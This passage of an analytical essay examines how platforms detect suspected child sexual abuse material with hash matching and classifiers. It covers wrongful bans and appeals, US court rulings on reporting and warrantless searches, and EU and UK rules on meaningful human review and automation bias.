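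In March 2026 Meta announced a larger role for AI in deciding which accounts break its rules. Constantin writes that AI would also handle the appeals. According to Ströbele Romero, the announcement said that people would still play a central role in the most critical decisions, including appeals against disabled accounts. European law gives users some right to human oversight of appeals. Ströbele Romero asked Meta whether it guaranteed that oversight, and how an appeal could work if the system that imposed the ban also decided the appeal. Meta didn't answer either question.

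An appeal adds protection for an innocent user only if something changes, such as the evidence, the question or who decides. If the same model examines the same picture twice, it will probably make the same mistake twice. A different model could help, provided that it doesn't get the same pictures wrong.

Meta's spokesman Daniel Roberts said that the new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. He added that older tools had banned all five accounts the New York Times had asked about, so those cases are no evidence against the new ones. But Meta's figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the staff were wrong and who decided what counted as a mistake. If Meta measures mistakes by counting successful appeals, and software now rejects more appeals, recorded mistakes would fall without any gain in accuracy. If the 13% refers to mistakes per decision,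 total mistakes would still rise once the tools made over about 15% more decisions than the staff had.

The Oversight Board's first decision on a permanent ban, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (June 2026), upheld Meta's ban of an Instagram user who had twice posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. But the Board found problems with the system as a whole. Meta's public explanations contradict each other: one page lists a 30-day restriction after five violations and another after ten. Instagram users lose the ability to broadcast live as they accumulate violations, but Meta has no further penalty before a permanent ban. For child exploitation content, one violation can be enough for a ban, so a user can lose the account if a reviewer wrongly confirms a match.

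The Oversight Board received more than 750 public comments. Many people wrote that Meta had banned them for child exploitation content although they had never posted any, and many believed that software had also decided their appeals. One user claimed in the Board's *Public Comments Portal* that Meta had repeatedly suspended and reinstated the same account before imposing a "final" ban without citing a specific post.

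The Board published these complaints without investigating them. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* says the Board "found" that Meta fails to give banned users meaningful assistance, but in the decision that claim comes from commenters. The Board's own, more cautious conclusions are that companies should let users give written reasons for an appeal, tell them what part automation played, and prioritize human review in borderline cases. It made no formal recommendations to Meta, and its rules don't allow it to hear appeals from banned users.

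### Asking somebody outside the company

People in the EU can take some disputes to an independent body, such as Appeals Centre Europe. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers cases involving Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller services from April 2025 to March 2026. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases in which it saw the content. Most of those cases were complaints that a platform had left something harmful online, so the figure is not strong evidence that platforms wrongly punish users.

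| Type of decision | Share the centre overturned after seeing the content |
|---|---|
| Content left online | 63% of more than 2,100 |
| Content removed | 52% of nearly 600 |
| Accounts suspended | 35% of fewer than 150 |

In far more cases, the centre never saw the content. It made 7,378 of its 10,285 decisions (72%) in the user's favour by default, because the platform had sent nothing within 30 days. Counting these as successful appeals would raise the overturn rate to 88%, but that rate would mostly measure how often platforms fail to cooperate. The centre's previous report was widely quoted as showing that it overturned "more than three-quarters" of decisions. Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe's First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* shows that this figure combined default decisions with those in which the centre reviewed the content.

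The default problem is worst for suspended accounts. The centre received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, and Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100. Meta might have sent the cases that were easiest to find or defend, and people who seek outside help may have better cases than other users, so the 35% is not a reliable estimate for suspended accounts in general. It still shows that outside reviewers who know a platform's verdict can reject it in a good share of cases.

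Winning may not achieve much, because the centre's decisions aren't binding. RTÉ reported that Meta had carried out about half of those it responded to by August 2025. The centre's initial funding also complicates its independence from Meta. *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act*, from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, notes that the centre began with a grant from the trust that funds the Oversight Board. Meta created and funded that Board.

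The centre could not have helped Mark or Cassio even if they had lived in Europe, because it doesn't take cases about CSAM. The closest category it reviews is content that platforms removed as adult nudity or sexual activity, and it disagreed with 111 of 229 of those removals (48%). Among the cases that reach the centre, platforms evidently make many mistakes about which naked pictures their rules allow.

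### Winning the appeal and losing the list

A successful appeal restores one post or account. If a wrong entry on a hash list caused the match, the software will keep flagging every other copy. This happened with the Colombian cartoon of police beating a man. Meta's staff had put it on a list of material connected with criminal organisations, and the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) explains why successful appeals didn't remove it from the list.

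As a safeguard against bad entries, Meta required two reviewers to agree before adding an image to this type of list. Meta nevertheless blamed the cartoon's inclusion on a mistake by "a human reviewer", and it is unclear from the decision what the other reviewer did. Either both reviewers misjudged the cartoon, or the safeguard failed in some other way.

The software then removed the cartoon wherever it found it, in old posts as well as new ones. Of the 215 people who appealed, all but five won, even though the appeal reviewers knew that Meta had already removed the cartoon. This is good evidence that reviewers can judge an appeal afresh, at least when the picture is plainly a political cartoon and they risk little by restoring it.

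The user whose case reached the Board had already lost an appeal. The reviewer dropped the original accusation of supporting a dangerous organisation, but upheld the removal on the grounds that the cartoon incited violence. Meta later admitted that both reasons were wrong. The reviewer may have expected a removed post to be forbidden and looked for a rule it broke, which would be a kind of priming, or may have honestly misread a violent picture. We can't tell which from one case.

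Each appeal reviewer decided about one post, and none of their decisions removed the cartoon from the list. Meta's alarm for entries that lead to many successful appeals alerted the engineering team around the time of the removals, but nobody had reviewed the entry a month later, when the Board took up the case. Meta then restored the remaining posts and cancelled their owners' penalties.

Meta would not let the Board publish how many cartoon posts it had removed. In Meta's later figures for CSAM in the EU, users appealed between 5% and 7% of actions. If the people who posted the cartoon appealed at the same rate, Meta removed roughly 3,000 to 4,200 posts. Most of the people affected would then not have appealed, and would have depended entirely on somebody correcting the list.

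In its reply to the Board, Meta described an "appeals circuit breaker", which suspends an entry after a small number of successful appeals so that staff can review it. Some teams already pick out entries with many appeals within 48 hours. When staff find that an item is harmless, they can add it to a separate list of items that the software ignores. Meta refused to publish error rates for its lists, saying that the figures could be confusing without context and that a later step may correct an earlier mistake.

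A circuit breaker suits a cartoon that thousands of people have posted. It would do little for a private photograph on a list of child abuse images, because perhaps only two parents and a grandmother have a copy. They could file three appeals at most, and the circuit breaker counts only successful ones. Mark appealed twice, first with a medical explanation and then with a police report, but both appeals failed, so they would not have triggered it.

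## What happens in the United States when a match is reported and nobody has looked?

American law can punish a company for failing to report CSAM, but it rarely lets a customer sue over a mistaken report. A company that learns of an "apparent violation" on its service must tell NCMEC as soon as reasonably possible, though it doesn't have to search for violations. If it knowingly and wilfully fails to report, it can be fined up to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Another provision blocks most lawsuits over a report, unless the company engaged in intentional misconduct, acted for an unrelated purpose or acted with "actual malice". In defamation law, actual malice means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is.

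The Stored Communications Act, a privacy law, generally forbids companies to hand over customers' files, but it makes an exception for required reports to NCMEC. The legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn explains in *Verizon and Its Cloud Vendor Must Face Lawsuit* that without this exception, a company that found CSAM would risk a fine for not reporting it and a lawsuit for reporting it. But the threat of a fine, combined with protection for reporting, also encourages companies to report doubtful material and leave NCMEC and the police to assess it.

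Suppose a company thinks a matched file has a probability $p$ of being illegal. Not reporting an illegal file would cost the company $F$ on average, and reporting an innocent one would cost it $L$. Reporting is then cheaper whenever:

$$p > \frac{L}{F + L}$$

If $F$ is $100,000 and $L$ is $1,000, the company should report any file that is more than about 1% likely to be illegal. If immunity reduces $L$ to zero, the company should report every match, however doubtful. The formula leaves out the customer's lost account and the police search because the company doesn't bear those harms. A reviewer who catches wrongful flags therefore saves the company almost nothing in legal costs. Many companies pay for reviewers anyway, presumably because they also care about their customers and reputation.

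### The pictures in William Lawshe's account

William Lawshe kept legal adult pornography in his Verizon cloud storage, which a contractor called Synchronoss ran. Synchronoss compared customers' files with lists of hashes, some of which came from NCMEC with a tag describing the picture. Two of Lawshe's pictures matched. These facts come from his complaint, which the judge had to assume was true at that stage of the case, when the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled in *Lawshe v. Verizon Communications Inc. et al* on 28 February 2025.

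| | First picture | Second picture |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to NCMEC | 29 October 2022 | 25 January 2023 |
| NCMEC's tag | "Apparent" CSAM | "Unconfirmed" CSAM |
| What the tag means | The picture clearly involves a child | The person's age is in doubt |
| What it showed, according to Lawshe | Adults | Adults |
| Could Lawshe sue over the report? | No | Yes |

According to the complaint, Synchronoss sent such reports instantly, without anyone looking at the pictures. Yet the second report stated that Synchronoss had viewed the entire file, that the picture was not publicly available, and that it showed a "pre-pubescent" minor. Lawshe said none of this was true and that the picture carried a public website's watermark. The description also didn't fit the tag, since an analyst who can't tell whether someone is 17 or 20 wouldn't call that person prepubescent.

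NCMEC passed both reports to the police, who arrested Lawshe because of the second one. He later got the charges dropped and sued several officials, as well as Verizon and Synchronoss.

The judge held that immunity covers only reports the law requires. An "apparent" tag was enough to require a report, but an "unconfirmed" tag meant only that someone at NCMEC had once been unable to decide. The second report was therefore voluntary, and neither the immunity nor the privacy law's exception protected it. The judge added that even if the law had required the report, its false statements could amount to actual malice.

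This ruling would have helped users least when NCMEC was most confident. If Lawshe is right, the "apparent" tag was just as wrong as the "unconfirmed" one, but he couldn't sue over it. In a footnote, the judge quotes testimony from an earlier Florida case that NCMEC listed a file only after at least two analysts had reached the same conclusion. Lawshe said anyone could see that the people in his pictures were adults. Either both analysts made an obvious mistake about the first picture, perhaps because the second analyst knew the first analyst's answer, or the people's ages were harder to judge than he claimed.

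An NCMEC official also testified that the centre doesn't regard its labels as definitive and relies on the police to assess each file. If the complaint is accurate, Synchronoss relied on NCMEC's label, NCMEC relied on the police, and the police had a report stating that Synchronoss had looked at the file. Each could reasonably have thought that somebody else had checked it.

Lawshe compared the companies to someone who knows that one of ten packages contains a bomb and mails all ten. The judge rejected the comparison because Lawshe had given no facts about how often matches were wrong. Few customers could provide them, because companies rarely publish the figures needed to work out an error rate. The judge did not decide whether a match that no employee has seen gives a company "actual knowledge", because Lawshe's lawyer hadn't argued the point sufficiently.

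Verizon asked the judge to reconsider. According to Perkins Coie's *Can Providers Be Sued for Mistaken CSAM Reports?*, Verizon said that NCMEC does not tell it which entries are "unconfirmed". If so, Verizon couldn't have singled out the doubtful matches for review. The parties settled in January 2026 and jointly asked the judge to vacate the ruling. The judge did so on 2 February, so the ruling no longer has any legal force.

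Five weeks later, another court, the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, read the reporting duty broadly. In a footnote in *United States v. Lowers*, Judge Thacker (2026) wrote for the court that companies must report even "debatable" CSAM. In *Fourth Circuit Clarifies Two Important Points for Providers* (2026), the law firm ZwillGen says it expects this to help defeat efforts to narrow companies' discretion to report. On this reading, companies must report a picture that one reviewer thinks is probably innocent and another thinks is probably illegal.

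### Should somebody look at every match?

Pfefferkorn welcomed the end of the Lawshe ruling, although she thinks companies report too much. She objects that reviewing every match would be slow and expensive, and would expose many more people to abuse images. Some reviewers have already sued companies over the trauma. Review also invades the privacy of users whose pictures are innocent, though less than a report to the authorities does. And if companies had to defend individual reports in court, they might stop searching, since the law doesn't require them to search.

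The ruling required some further investigation when all the company knew was that a person's age was uncertain, but it didn't require review of every match. Pfefferkorn replies that the judge gave no general test for which tags are safe to rely on. She also points out that appeals courts disagree about how far a hash match can be trusted, so another court might extend the requirement to every match.

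The judge's main evidence that review is practical was a list of companies whose staff look at images. But according to the judge's notes, Google and AOL employees looked at pictures before tagging them as CSAM. That checks the images being tagged, but it doesn't mean that anyone looked at a later customer's matching copy.

How hard it is to review every match depends on the company. Meta sent about 85% of the nearly 36 million reports that NCMEC received in 2023, or roughly 30 million. If each report contained one file and a reviewer spent 30 seconds on it, the viewing would take 250,000 hours, or 250 people each doing 1,000 hours a year. Reports with several files would take longer. A company of Meta's size could afford this, so the harm to reviewers is a more serious objection than the expense. A small company may have few matches but nobody trained to judge them.

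Pfefferkorn also asks how review would have helped Lawshe. If his pictures so obviously showed adults, why did the police arrest him? Perhaps the ages of the people in them weren't obvious, and a reviewer at Synchronoss might have made the same mistake. Or perhaps the officers trusted a report stating that the company had seen a prepubescent child. In that case, someone at Synchronoss who looked at the picture before that description existed would have had a better chance of judging it correctly, though they would still have known about the match.

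Her objections are much weaker against the judge's second reason, the allegedly false statements. A company does not need to hire reviewers to avoid claiming that it viewed a file. If a rule removed immunity only for such false statements, automated reporting would stay legal, and the police would at least know that nobody had looked.

### Amazon's million wrong reports

In 2025 Amazon's software scanned billions of items from the public web that the company planned to train AI models on, and reported 1,098,047 of them to NCMEC as possible CSAM. Bloomberg revealed the source of these reports in January 2026. In The Star's reprint of the story, *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), an Amazon spokesperson says the company deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold", which produced "a high percentage of false positives". An exact hash either matches or doesn't,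 so the word "threshold" suggests that Amazon used perceptual hashes with a generous limit.

Even a specialist at first assumed the matches were correct. On the day of the Bloomberg story, Pfefferkorn wrote on the website of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society that every report flagged known CSAM. Within days she corrected this, writing that many of the reports were not of CSAM.

In a letter of 22 April to Senator Charles Grassley, Amazon (2026) said that human review had confirmed only 4,376 of the reported items. The other 1,093,671 (99.6%) were false positives, and Amazon retracted those reports.

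Because known abuse images were rare in the data, the software may still have had a low false positive rate. If Amazon scanned five billion items, for example, the software correctly ignored about 99.98% of the innocent ones, even though 249 of every 250 reports Amazon sent were wrong.

A person could have discovered the problem in minutes. With 99.6% of flags wrong, a random sample of ten would contain no CSAM at all 96% of the time:

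$$0.996^{10} \approx 96\%$$

Amazon apparently had people review the matches only after reporting them. If the reviewers checked every item and spent ten seconds on each, the review took about 3,000 hours, less than two years' work for one person.

These mistakes probably led to no searches or arrests, because the items came from public web pages and not from customers' accounts. They still added to the material that NCMEC has to sort through to find children in danger. By contrast, Amazon says in its transparency report for 2025 that people verify hash matches in Amazon Photos, where customers store their own pictures. The service reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts. Amazon doesn't say how many matches the reviewers rejected, which would show how often they thought the software had wrongly flagged a customer.

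### What a tick in a box tells the police

NCMEC can't legally open a reported file unless the company has ticked a box saying it viewed the file. The Stanford Internet Observatory found that companies often don't tick the box.

In the Lowers case, someone uploaded 156 files to Google Drive in September 2019, and software matched all of them with hashes of apparent CSAM. A Google reviewer opened 31 of the files and confirmed each one. Google's report recorded which files the reviewer had opened. An NCMEC employee then opened the same 31, and neither person looked at the other 125.

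According to Thacker, Google sometimes has a reviewer confirm a match and sometimes reports it without looking. This helps explain why testimony in the Brillhart case described matches going straight to NCMEC, although Google has said publicly that reviewers help confirm them. It also means a user with a single wrongly matched photograph can't count on anyone looking at it before the police do.

Even an accurate tick doesn't show how well the reviewer looked. A false tick is worse than an empty box, because an officer may treat a review that never happened as evidence.

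### May the police open a file that nobody at the company has opened?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government, so police usually need a warrant to open somebody's private files. The amendment doesn't restrict private companies. Under the private-search doctrine, if a company searches a customer's files on its own initiative, police can generally repeat that search without a warrant, provided they don't go further.

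Two Supreme Court cases show how far the government can follow up on a private search without a warrant. In *Walter v. United States* (1980), packages of films went to the wrong recipient, who opened them and saw explicit drawings and descriptions on the boxes. The recipient held a film up to the light but couldn't make out what it showed. FBI agents then watched the films on a projector, and the Court held that they had needed a warrant. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a delivery company opened a damaged package and found bags of white powder. The Court held that a federal agent could reopen the package without a warrant because it was virtually certain that he would find nothing else of significance.

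Appeals courts disagree about which case a hash match resembles.

| Federal appeals court | Main case | May police open a matched file that no employee opened? |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit | Reddick (2018) | Yes |
| Sixth Circuit | Miller (2020) | Yes |
| Eleventh Circuit | Brillhart (July 2026) | Yes |
| Ninth Circuit | Wilson (2021) | No, they need a warrant |
| Second Circuit | Maher (2024) | No, they need a warrant |
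| Fourth Circuit | Lowers (March 2026) | No, they need a warrant |

Newsom, who wrote the Brillhart ruling, gives the best case for letting police open the file. A Google employee had already seen an identical file in another account and judged it to be CSAM. The match established that the suspect's file was the same, probably more reliably than a person comparing two pictures could have. So opening the file told the officer nothing important that Google didn't already know. Newsom rejects the comparison between a hash and the labels on the film boxes in *Walter*, because a person writes a label to describe a film, whereas software computes a hash from the file itself.

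He goes too far when he writes that a hash "is the content". As he also explains, nobody can reconstruct a picture from its hash. People can tell from a hash what a file shows only if somebody has already looked at a file with the same hash and described it correctly.

Thacker's best argument for requiring a warrant is that nobody had opened these files. Fourth Amendment rights are personal, so Lowers couldn't have objected if police had searched a stranger's account. She argues that Google's look at a stranger's copy therefore couldn't take away his own right to privacy. She also compares a digital file to a sealed envelope, which police normally need a warrant to open, however strongly they suspect it contains something illegal.

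Thacker also argues that if the match or the earlier reviewer was wrong, an officer who opens the file sees something private and legal. Courts let police use a drug-sniffing dog or a chemical test without a warrant because these reveal only whether drugs are present, whereas opening a file reveals everything in it. She cites *United States v. Holmes* (2024), in which Facebook reported a match for "apparent" CSAM that didn't meet the federal definition, and an FBI agent opened the images without a warrant.

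Newsom could answer that the same thing can happen after any private search. The employees in *Jacobsen* might have found sugar, and the agent could still have repeated their search. But they had opened the package the agent searched, while Google hadn't opened Brillhart's file. So the two courts disagree mainly about whether looking at one copy of a picture counts as looking at every copy.

### What the accuracy figures measure

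Newsom relies heavily on the "near-perfect accuracy" of hash matching, a phrase he quotes from the Sixth Circuit. The hash in Brillhart's case seems to have been MD5, an exact hash, and the evidence about it supports the conclusion that two files are identical. That evidence does not cover how often Google's reviewers misjudge the first file.

Reviewers' mistakes matter far more to an innocent user than coincidental matches do. Suppose one match in a billion is a coincidence and one list entry in 1,000 is wrong. If every entry is equally likely to produce a match, one matched file in 1,000 is innocent, and list errors cause a million times as many wrongful matches as coincidences do. A court told only the one-in-a-billion figure would greatly underestimate the risk.

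The Lowers case had even less evidence. A government lawyer told the appeals judges that the accuracy of hash matching was "more than 1 in 9.2 quintillion". When they asked which expert had testified to this, the lawyer admitted none had. The trial judge had taken the figure from other cases. Thacker observes that the record contained nothing about how accurate Google's software or reviewers were, or how Google trained the reviewers to apply the legal definition.

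It did contain a Google employee's statement that the company's matching finds "exact or very similar" images, but an exact hash can't find images that are only similar. The three hashes that Thacker reproduces from Google's report have 32 characters, like MD5 hashes, which are exact. But Google could have found the files with a perceptual hash and listed exact hashes in the report. Newsom also cites an error rate of "one in fifty billion" from a 2025 ruling. Hany Farid gave the US Congress the same figure for PhotoDNA, a perceptual hash, so Newsom's list of accuracy figures seems to mix the two kinds of hash.

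The Wisconsin Supreme Court extended the private-search doctrine to a PhotoDNA match in January 2026. Snapchat's software had flagged a 16-second video in Michael Gasper's account, according to Wisconsin Law Journal's *Fourth Amendment* (2026). State Bar of Wisconsin's *Search and Seizure* reports that nobody at Snapchat or NCMEC had watched the video, but the court held that police could watch it without a warrant. PhotoDNA is designed to recognise altered copies, so a match is weaker evidence that two files are identical than an MD5 match is. Justice Rebecca Dallet agreed with the outcome but not with the court's reasoning. According to Courthouse News, she thought Snapchat had not learned from the match what happened in the video.

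Newsom leaves open whether any person must have looked at all. He didn't need to decide, because someone at Google had reviewed the original of Brillhart's file. The question will matter when a classifier flags a new picture and the company reports it without any employee having seen a copy. Such a picture could show a toddler in a paddling pool, and the officer would be the first person to review it.

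### What a warrant does for an innocent person

A warrant requirement protects an innocent user less than it seems to, because a judge can authorise a search even if nobody at the company, NCMEC or the police has looked at the user's picture. The judge needs only probable cause, meaning good reason to think the search will find evidence of a crime. The Second Circuit wrote in Maher's case that the hash match "may well have established probable cause" by itself. In May 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of Duane Lee Johnsen, according to Devin's Digest's *5/26/26* (2026). His warrant rested partly on hash matches, and officers hadn't viewed his own files.

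The scope of the first warrant then matters a great deal. Suppose software wrongly flags 100 people, and an officer who saw the pictures would clear 80 of them. If police can open the flagged files at once, they need to investigate only 20 people further. If they first get warrants for just the flagged files, the result is the same after some delay. But if they use the matches to get warrants for the users' entire accounts, all 100 people lose their privacy before anyone finds out that 80 of the pictures are harmless. Those 80 people would have lost less privacy if an officer had looked at one picture from each of them without a warrant.

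This isn't a good reason to abandon the warrant requirement, because an officer who opens the file without a warrant may also be primed by the match and still get a warrant for the account. Judges could reduce the danger by first authorising police to view only the matched file.

Searches can also affect people whose own accounts never held suspicious files. In the Lowers case, a detective in Chesapeake, Virginia, opened at least three files that nobody at Google or NCMEC had viewed, and used her descriptions of them to get a warrant for a house. A couple lived there with children aged 8 and 13. Police seized ten devices and found no CSAM on them. The couple's adult son had moved to North Carolina, where officers later found abuse images in his apartment.

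In Thacker, the court held that the detective had violated the Constitution but still allowed the later evidence, because it came to light months afterwards and through several intervening events. Even when a court excludes evidence, this helps only someone who is facing trial. It does not help a parent whom police clear after searching years of messages, and immunity will usually block that parent from suing the company that sent the report.

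The Supreme Court has not settled the issue, but it came closer in *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026), which held that police conducted a search when they obtained a man's location data from Google. Ten days later, Newsom called it a close question whether users have a protected expectation of privacy in illegal files they send through a company's service, and did not decide it. Gasper has asked the Supreme Court to hear his case. Wisconsin declined to file a response, and the Court then requested one, according to the docket (*Gasper v. Wisconsin*, 2026).

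In another *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, from October 2026, Fidell, Hardwicke and colleagues (2026) ask whether a user who accepts a company's right to review and disclose files has thereby allowed the government to search them without a warrant. Thacker said no, comparing a Google Drive user to a hotel guest, who expects the housekeeper to come in but not the police. If the Supreme Court disagreed with her, the dispute over hash matches could become much less important, because police could open a reported file whether or not anyone at the company had looked at it, as long as the user had accepted such terms.

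## What do European and British rules ask of the human reviewer?

European and British rules often require a person to take part in decisions prompted by software, and some require that the person be able to overrule the software. None of the rules that clearly cover content matching requires reviewers to judge a picture before learning that it was flagged.

A reviewer who always agrees with the machine satisfies a rule that somebody must look at every flag, but does not protect the parent whose paddling-pool photograph was flagged. The same reviewer could also satisfy a rule that reviewers must have the power to disagree, by having that power and never using it.

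| Rule | Must a person take part? | Must they be able to disagree? | Must they judge independently of the machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU interim rules, known material | Only "where necessary" | Not stated | No |
| EU interim rules, new material and grooming | Yes, before any report | Implied | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, for decisions with serious effects, with exceptions | Yes, according to regulators | No, but merely following the machine may not count as taking part |
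| Digital Services Act, complaints | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, for "high-risk" systems | Yes | No, but they must be able to stay aware of automation bias |
| Ofcom's draft guidance | For an "appropriate proportion" of matches | Implied | No |

### The EU's interim rules on scanning messages

EU privacy law normally forbids companies from scanning private messages. A temporary exception from 2021 let them voluntarily scan for CSAM and grooming. It lapsed on 3 April 2026 after the European Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending it, according to its *Child sexual abuse online* (2026). In July the EU adopted a replacement that runs until 3 April 2028, according to CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse* (2026). At Parliament's insistence, the new rules exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient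 can read.

The final text from the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states' governments, requires companies to ensure human oversight of their scanning and, "where necessary", human intervention. It also bars them from reporting grooming, or material "not previously identified" as CSAM, without "prior human confirmation".

If a classifier flags the paddling-pool picture in a parent's email, a person has to confirm the flag before the company reports it, but the company may report a hash-list match without anyone looking at the picture. An explanatory passage in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) describes hash matching this way, with companies reporting material "when a positive hit is returned" from a database of verified CSAM.

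The rules don't specify who must have previously identified the material. They also let a company create a hash of anything "reliably identified" as CSAM. So if a reviewer wrongly confirms the paddling-pool picture and the company lists its hash, every later copy counts as known material, and the company can report it without any further check.

The duty to confirm is also weak. It sets no minimum time, training or information for the reviewer, and somebody who clicks "confirm" on every picture arguably fulfils it. The best counter-argument is that another clause requires companies to report every "reasoned and verified suspicion". A suspicion that nobody has thought about is hardly reasoned, so a court could read the two clauses together and require the reviewer to make a real judgement.

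Companies have interpreted the broader duty of oversight differently. Google, Microsoft and LinkedIn told the European Commission that their analysts check hash databases or the items the hashes were made from, and Google also monitors how well its detection tools perform. The Commission states in its report that it takes no position on whether companies have interpreted the rules correctly, so the report doesn't establish whether checking the databases is enough or someone must also look at the matches.

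Users must be able to complain to the company and present their views. The company must tell them they can complain when it removes their content or blocks their account, but that clause doesn't cover a user whom the company only reports. That user may first hear of the report from the police. By then the company may have deleted the file, because it can't keep the data for more than 12 months after identifying the suspected abuse.

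Companies must also publish error rates for the different technologies they use. The five that reported under the old rules gave only combined figures. Neither set of rules requires companies to report how often reviewers wrongly confirm a flag.

### The permanent law and the nameless picture

Reuter (2026) reported in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that negotiators were due to finish the permanent law on 8 December 2026 but still disagreed on important points on 2 December. The member states want to make voluntary scanning permanent, but Parliament wants compulsory scanning aimed at suspects instead. The German Bar Association warned that a new proposal would remove the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the voluntary scheme. Meister (2026) reported in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* that the institutions had provisionally agreed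 in June to exclude encrypted content from the law entirely.

For human review, the most important open question is which material companies may look for. Parliament wants companies that search on their own initiative to look only for known material in the database of a new EU Centre (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*). This would protect the parent from being flagged by a classifier. But if the permanent law kept the interim rule, which requires human confirmation only for new material and grooming, companies could report everything they found in these searches without a human check, and an innocent user's safety would depend on the people who compile the database.

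The negotiators have also discussed "search plans", in which companies would apparently describe their technology and how they intend to avoid errors. According to Rudl, even the German delegation wasn't sure what the term meant. Such a plan would be a good place to require that reviewers work without seeing earlier verdicts.

An earlier draft came closer to regulating what the reviewer sees. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have let authorities order companies to scan for new CSAM, provided the companies pseudonymised detected material before a person verified it. Pseudonymised material has no name or other identifying detail, but someone with separately stored information can still trace it to a user.

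Pseudonymisation protects privacy well, and a reviewer who doesn't know whose picture it is can't be influenced by that person's name, reputation or past violations. That could help, since a randomly assigned criminal record swayed people in Stewart and Kukucka's experiment. But pseudonymisation does nothing about automation bias, because reviewers would see only flagged pictures and so would still know that software had flagged them.

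Hiding too much from reviewers could even hurt an innocent parent. Google's reviewers misjudged Mark's photographs of his son partly because they couldn't see the messages to the clinic. A better system would hide the parent's name and history but show that someone had sent the picture to a doctor who asked for it.

This safeguard applied to compulsory scanning, which the member states have since agreed to oppose. Reuter reports that negotiators are now discussing a deal with both voluntary scanning and broader scanning orders, so the safeguard could come back.

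### When does following a machine count as letting it decide?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. Closing an account that holds ten years of email would presumably have such an effect. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person put their case to a human and contest the decision.

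Under 2018 guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by having somebody approve every flag. Human involvement must be more than a "token gesture", and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets a similar test, under which a decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement".

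The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have been fully answerable, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA hadn't made the lending decision.

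Content matching can divide responsibility in the same way. In the Lawshe case, each organisation seems to have relied on another to do the checking. If a European company almost always followed an outside firm's flags, the SCHUFA ruling would support the argument that the flag itself was the decision. The argument is less certain where one company both produces the flag and reviews it, because the SCHUFA case involved two separate companies.

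It would be hard to prove that a reviewer draws strongly on the flag. The German court that referred the SCHUFA case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. A similarly high rate of agreement between reviewers and flags wouldn't show whether the reviewers were careful, because if 99% of flags are correct, a perfect reviewer will also confirm 99% of them. A court would need to know whether reviewers confirm innocent pictures more often when they know about the flag, and companies don't publish that.

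### Complaints, and Danny Mekić's case against X

The EU's Digital Services Act requires human involvement when a user complains about a removed post or suspended account, but not in the platform's first decision. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and platforms may not make these decisions "solely on the basis of automated means". If the complaint gives sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its original decision.

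This gives the user a person with the power to disagree. That person may have already worked on the case, and may read the first verdict before looking at the picture. "Supervision" might also be a weak requirement, because a member of staff who oversees thousands of automated recommendations a day could be said to supervise them all.

The rule covers platforms that spread users' content to the public, but exempts small companies. It generally doesn't cover private messages or personal photo storage, so it would help someone banned from Instagram over a public post more than a parent banned over a family picture their phone backed up.

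Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, sued X under the GDPR and the Digital Services Act. In October 2023 he posted about the EU's proposed law on scanning for CSAM. X's software linked the post with child sexual exploitation, and X made his account harder for others to find. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that the restriction was an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, and that it affected him significantly because he used the account for his work. In a separate ruling, the court found that X had broken the Digital Services Act by failing to explain the restriction properly or give him a workable way to contact the company.

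The case shows that Article 22 can protect people whom software has wrongly linked to child abuse, even when they have lost only visibility and not their account. But it was a fairly easy case, because no person at X had made the decision. If a moderator had glanced at the post and approved the restriction, Mekić would have had to show that this review wasn't meaningful. He could hardly have done that without records of what the moderator saw and how long they took.

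### The law that names automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to addressing the problem in the experiments. It requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that human overseers can understand the systems' limits, override their output and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

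Making reviewers aware of automation bias is a weak remedy. The labels influenced Fysh and Bindemann's students even when the students were told to ignore them. A company could satisfy this part of Article 14 with a training video and an on-screen warning while still showing reviewers a severity score beside every picture.

One paragraph sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it, though the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities. This comes closer to requiring independent judgement than any of the other rules. But both people may know what the machine concluded, and "separately" may still allow the second person to know the first one's answer. In the Mayfield fingerprint case, three checks by people who knew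 the earlier answer all missed the error.

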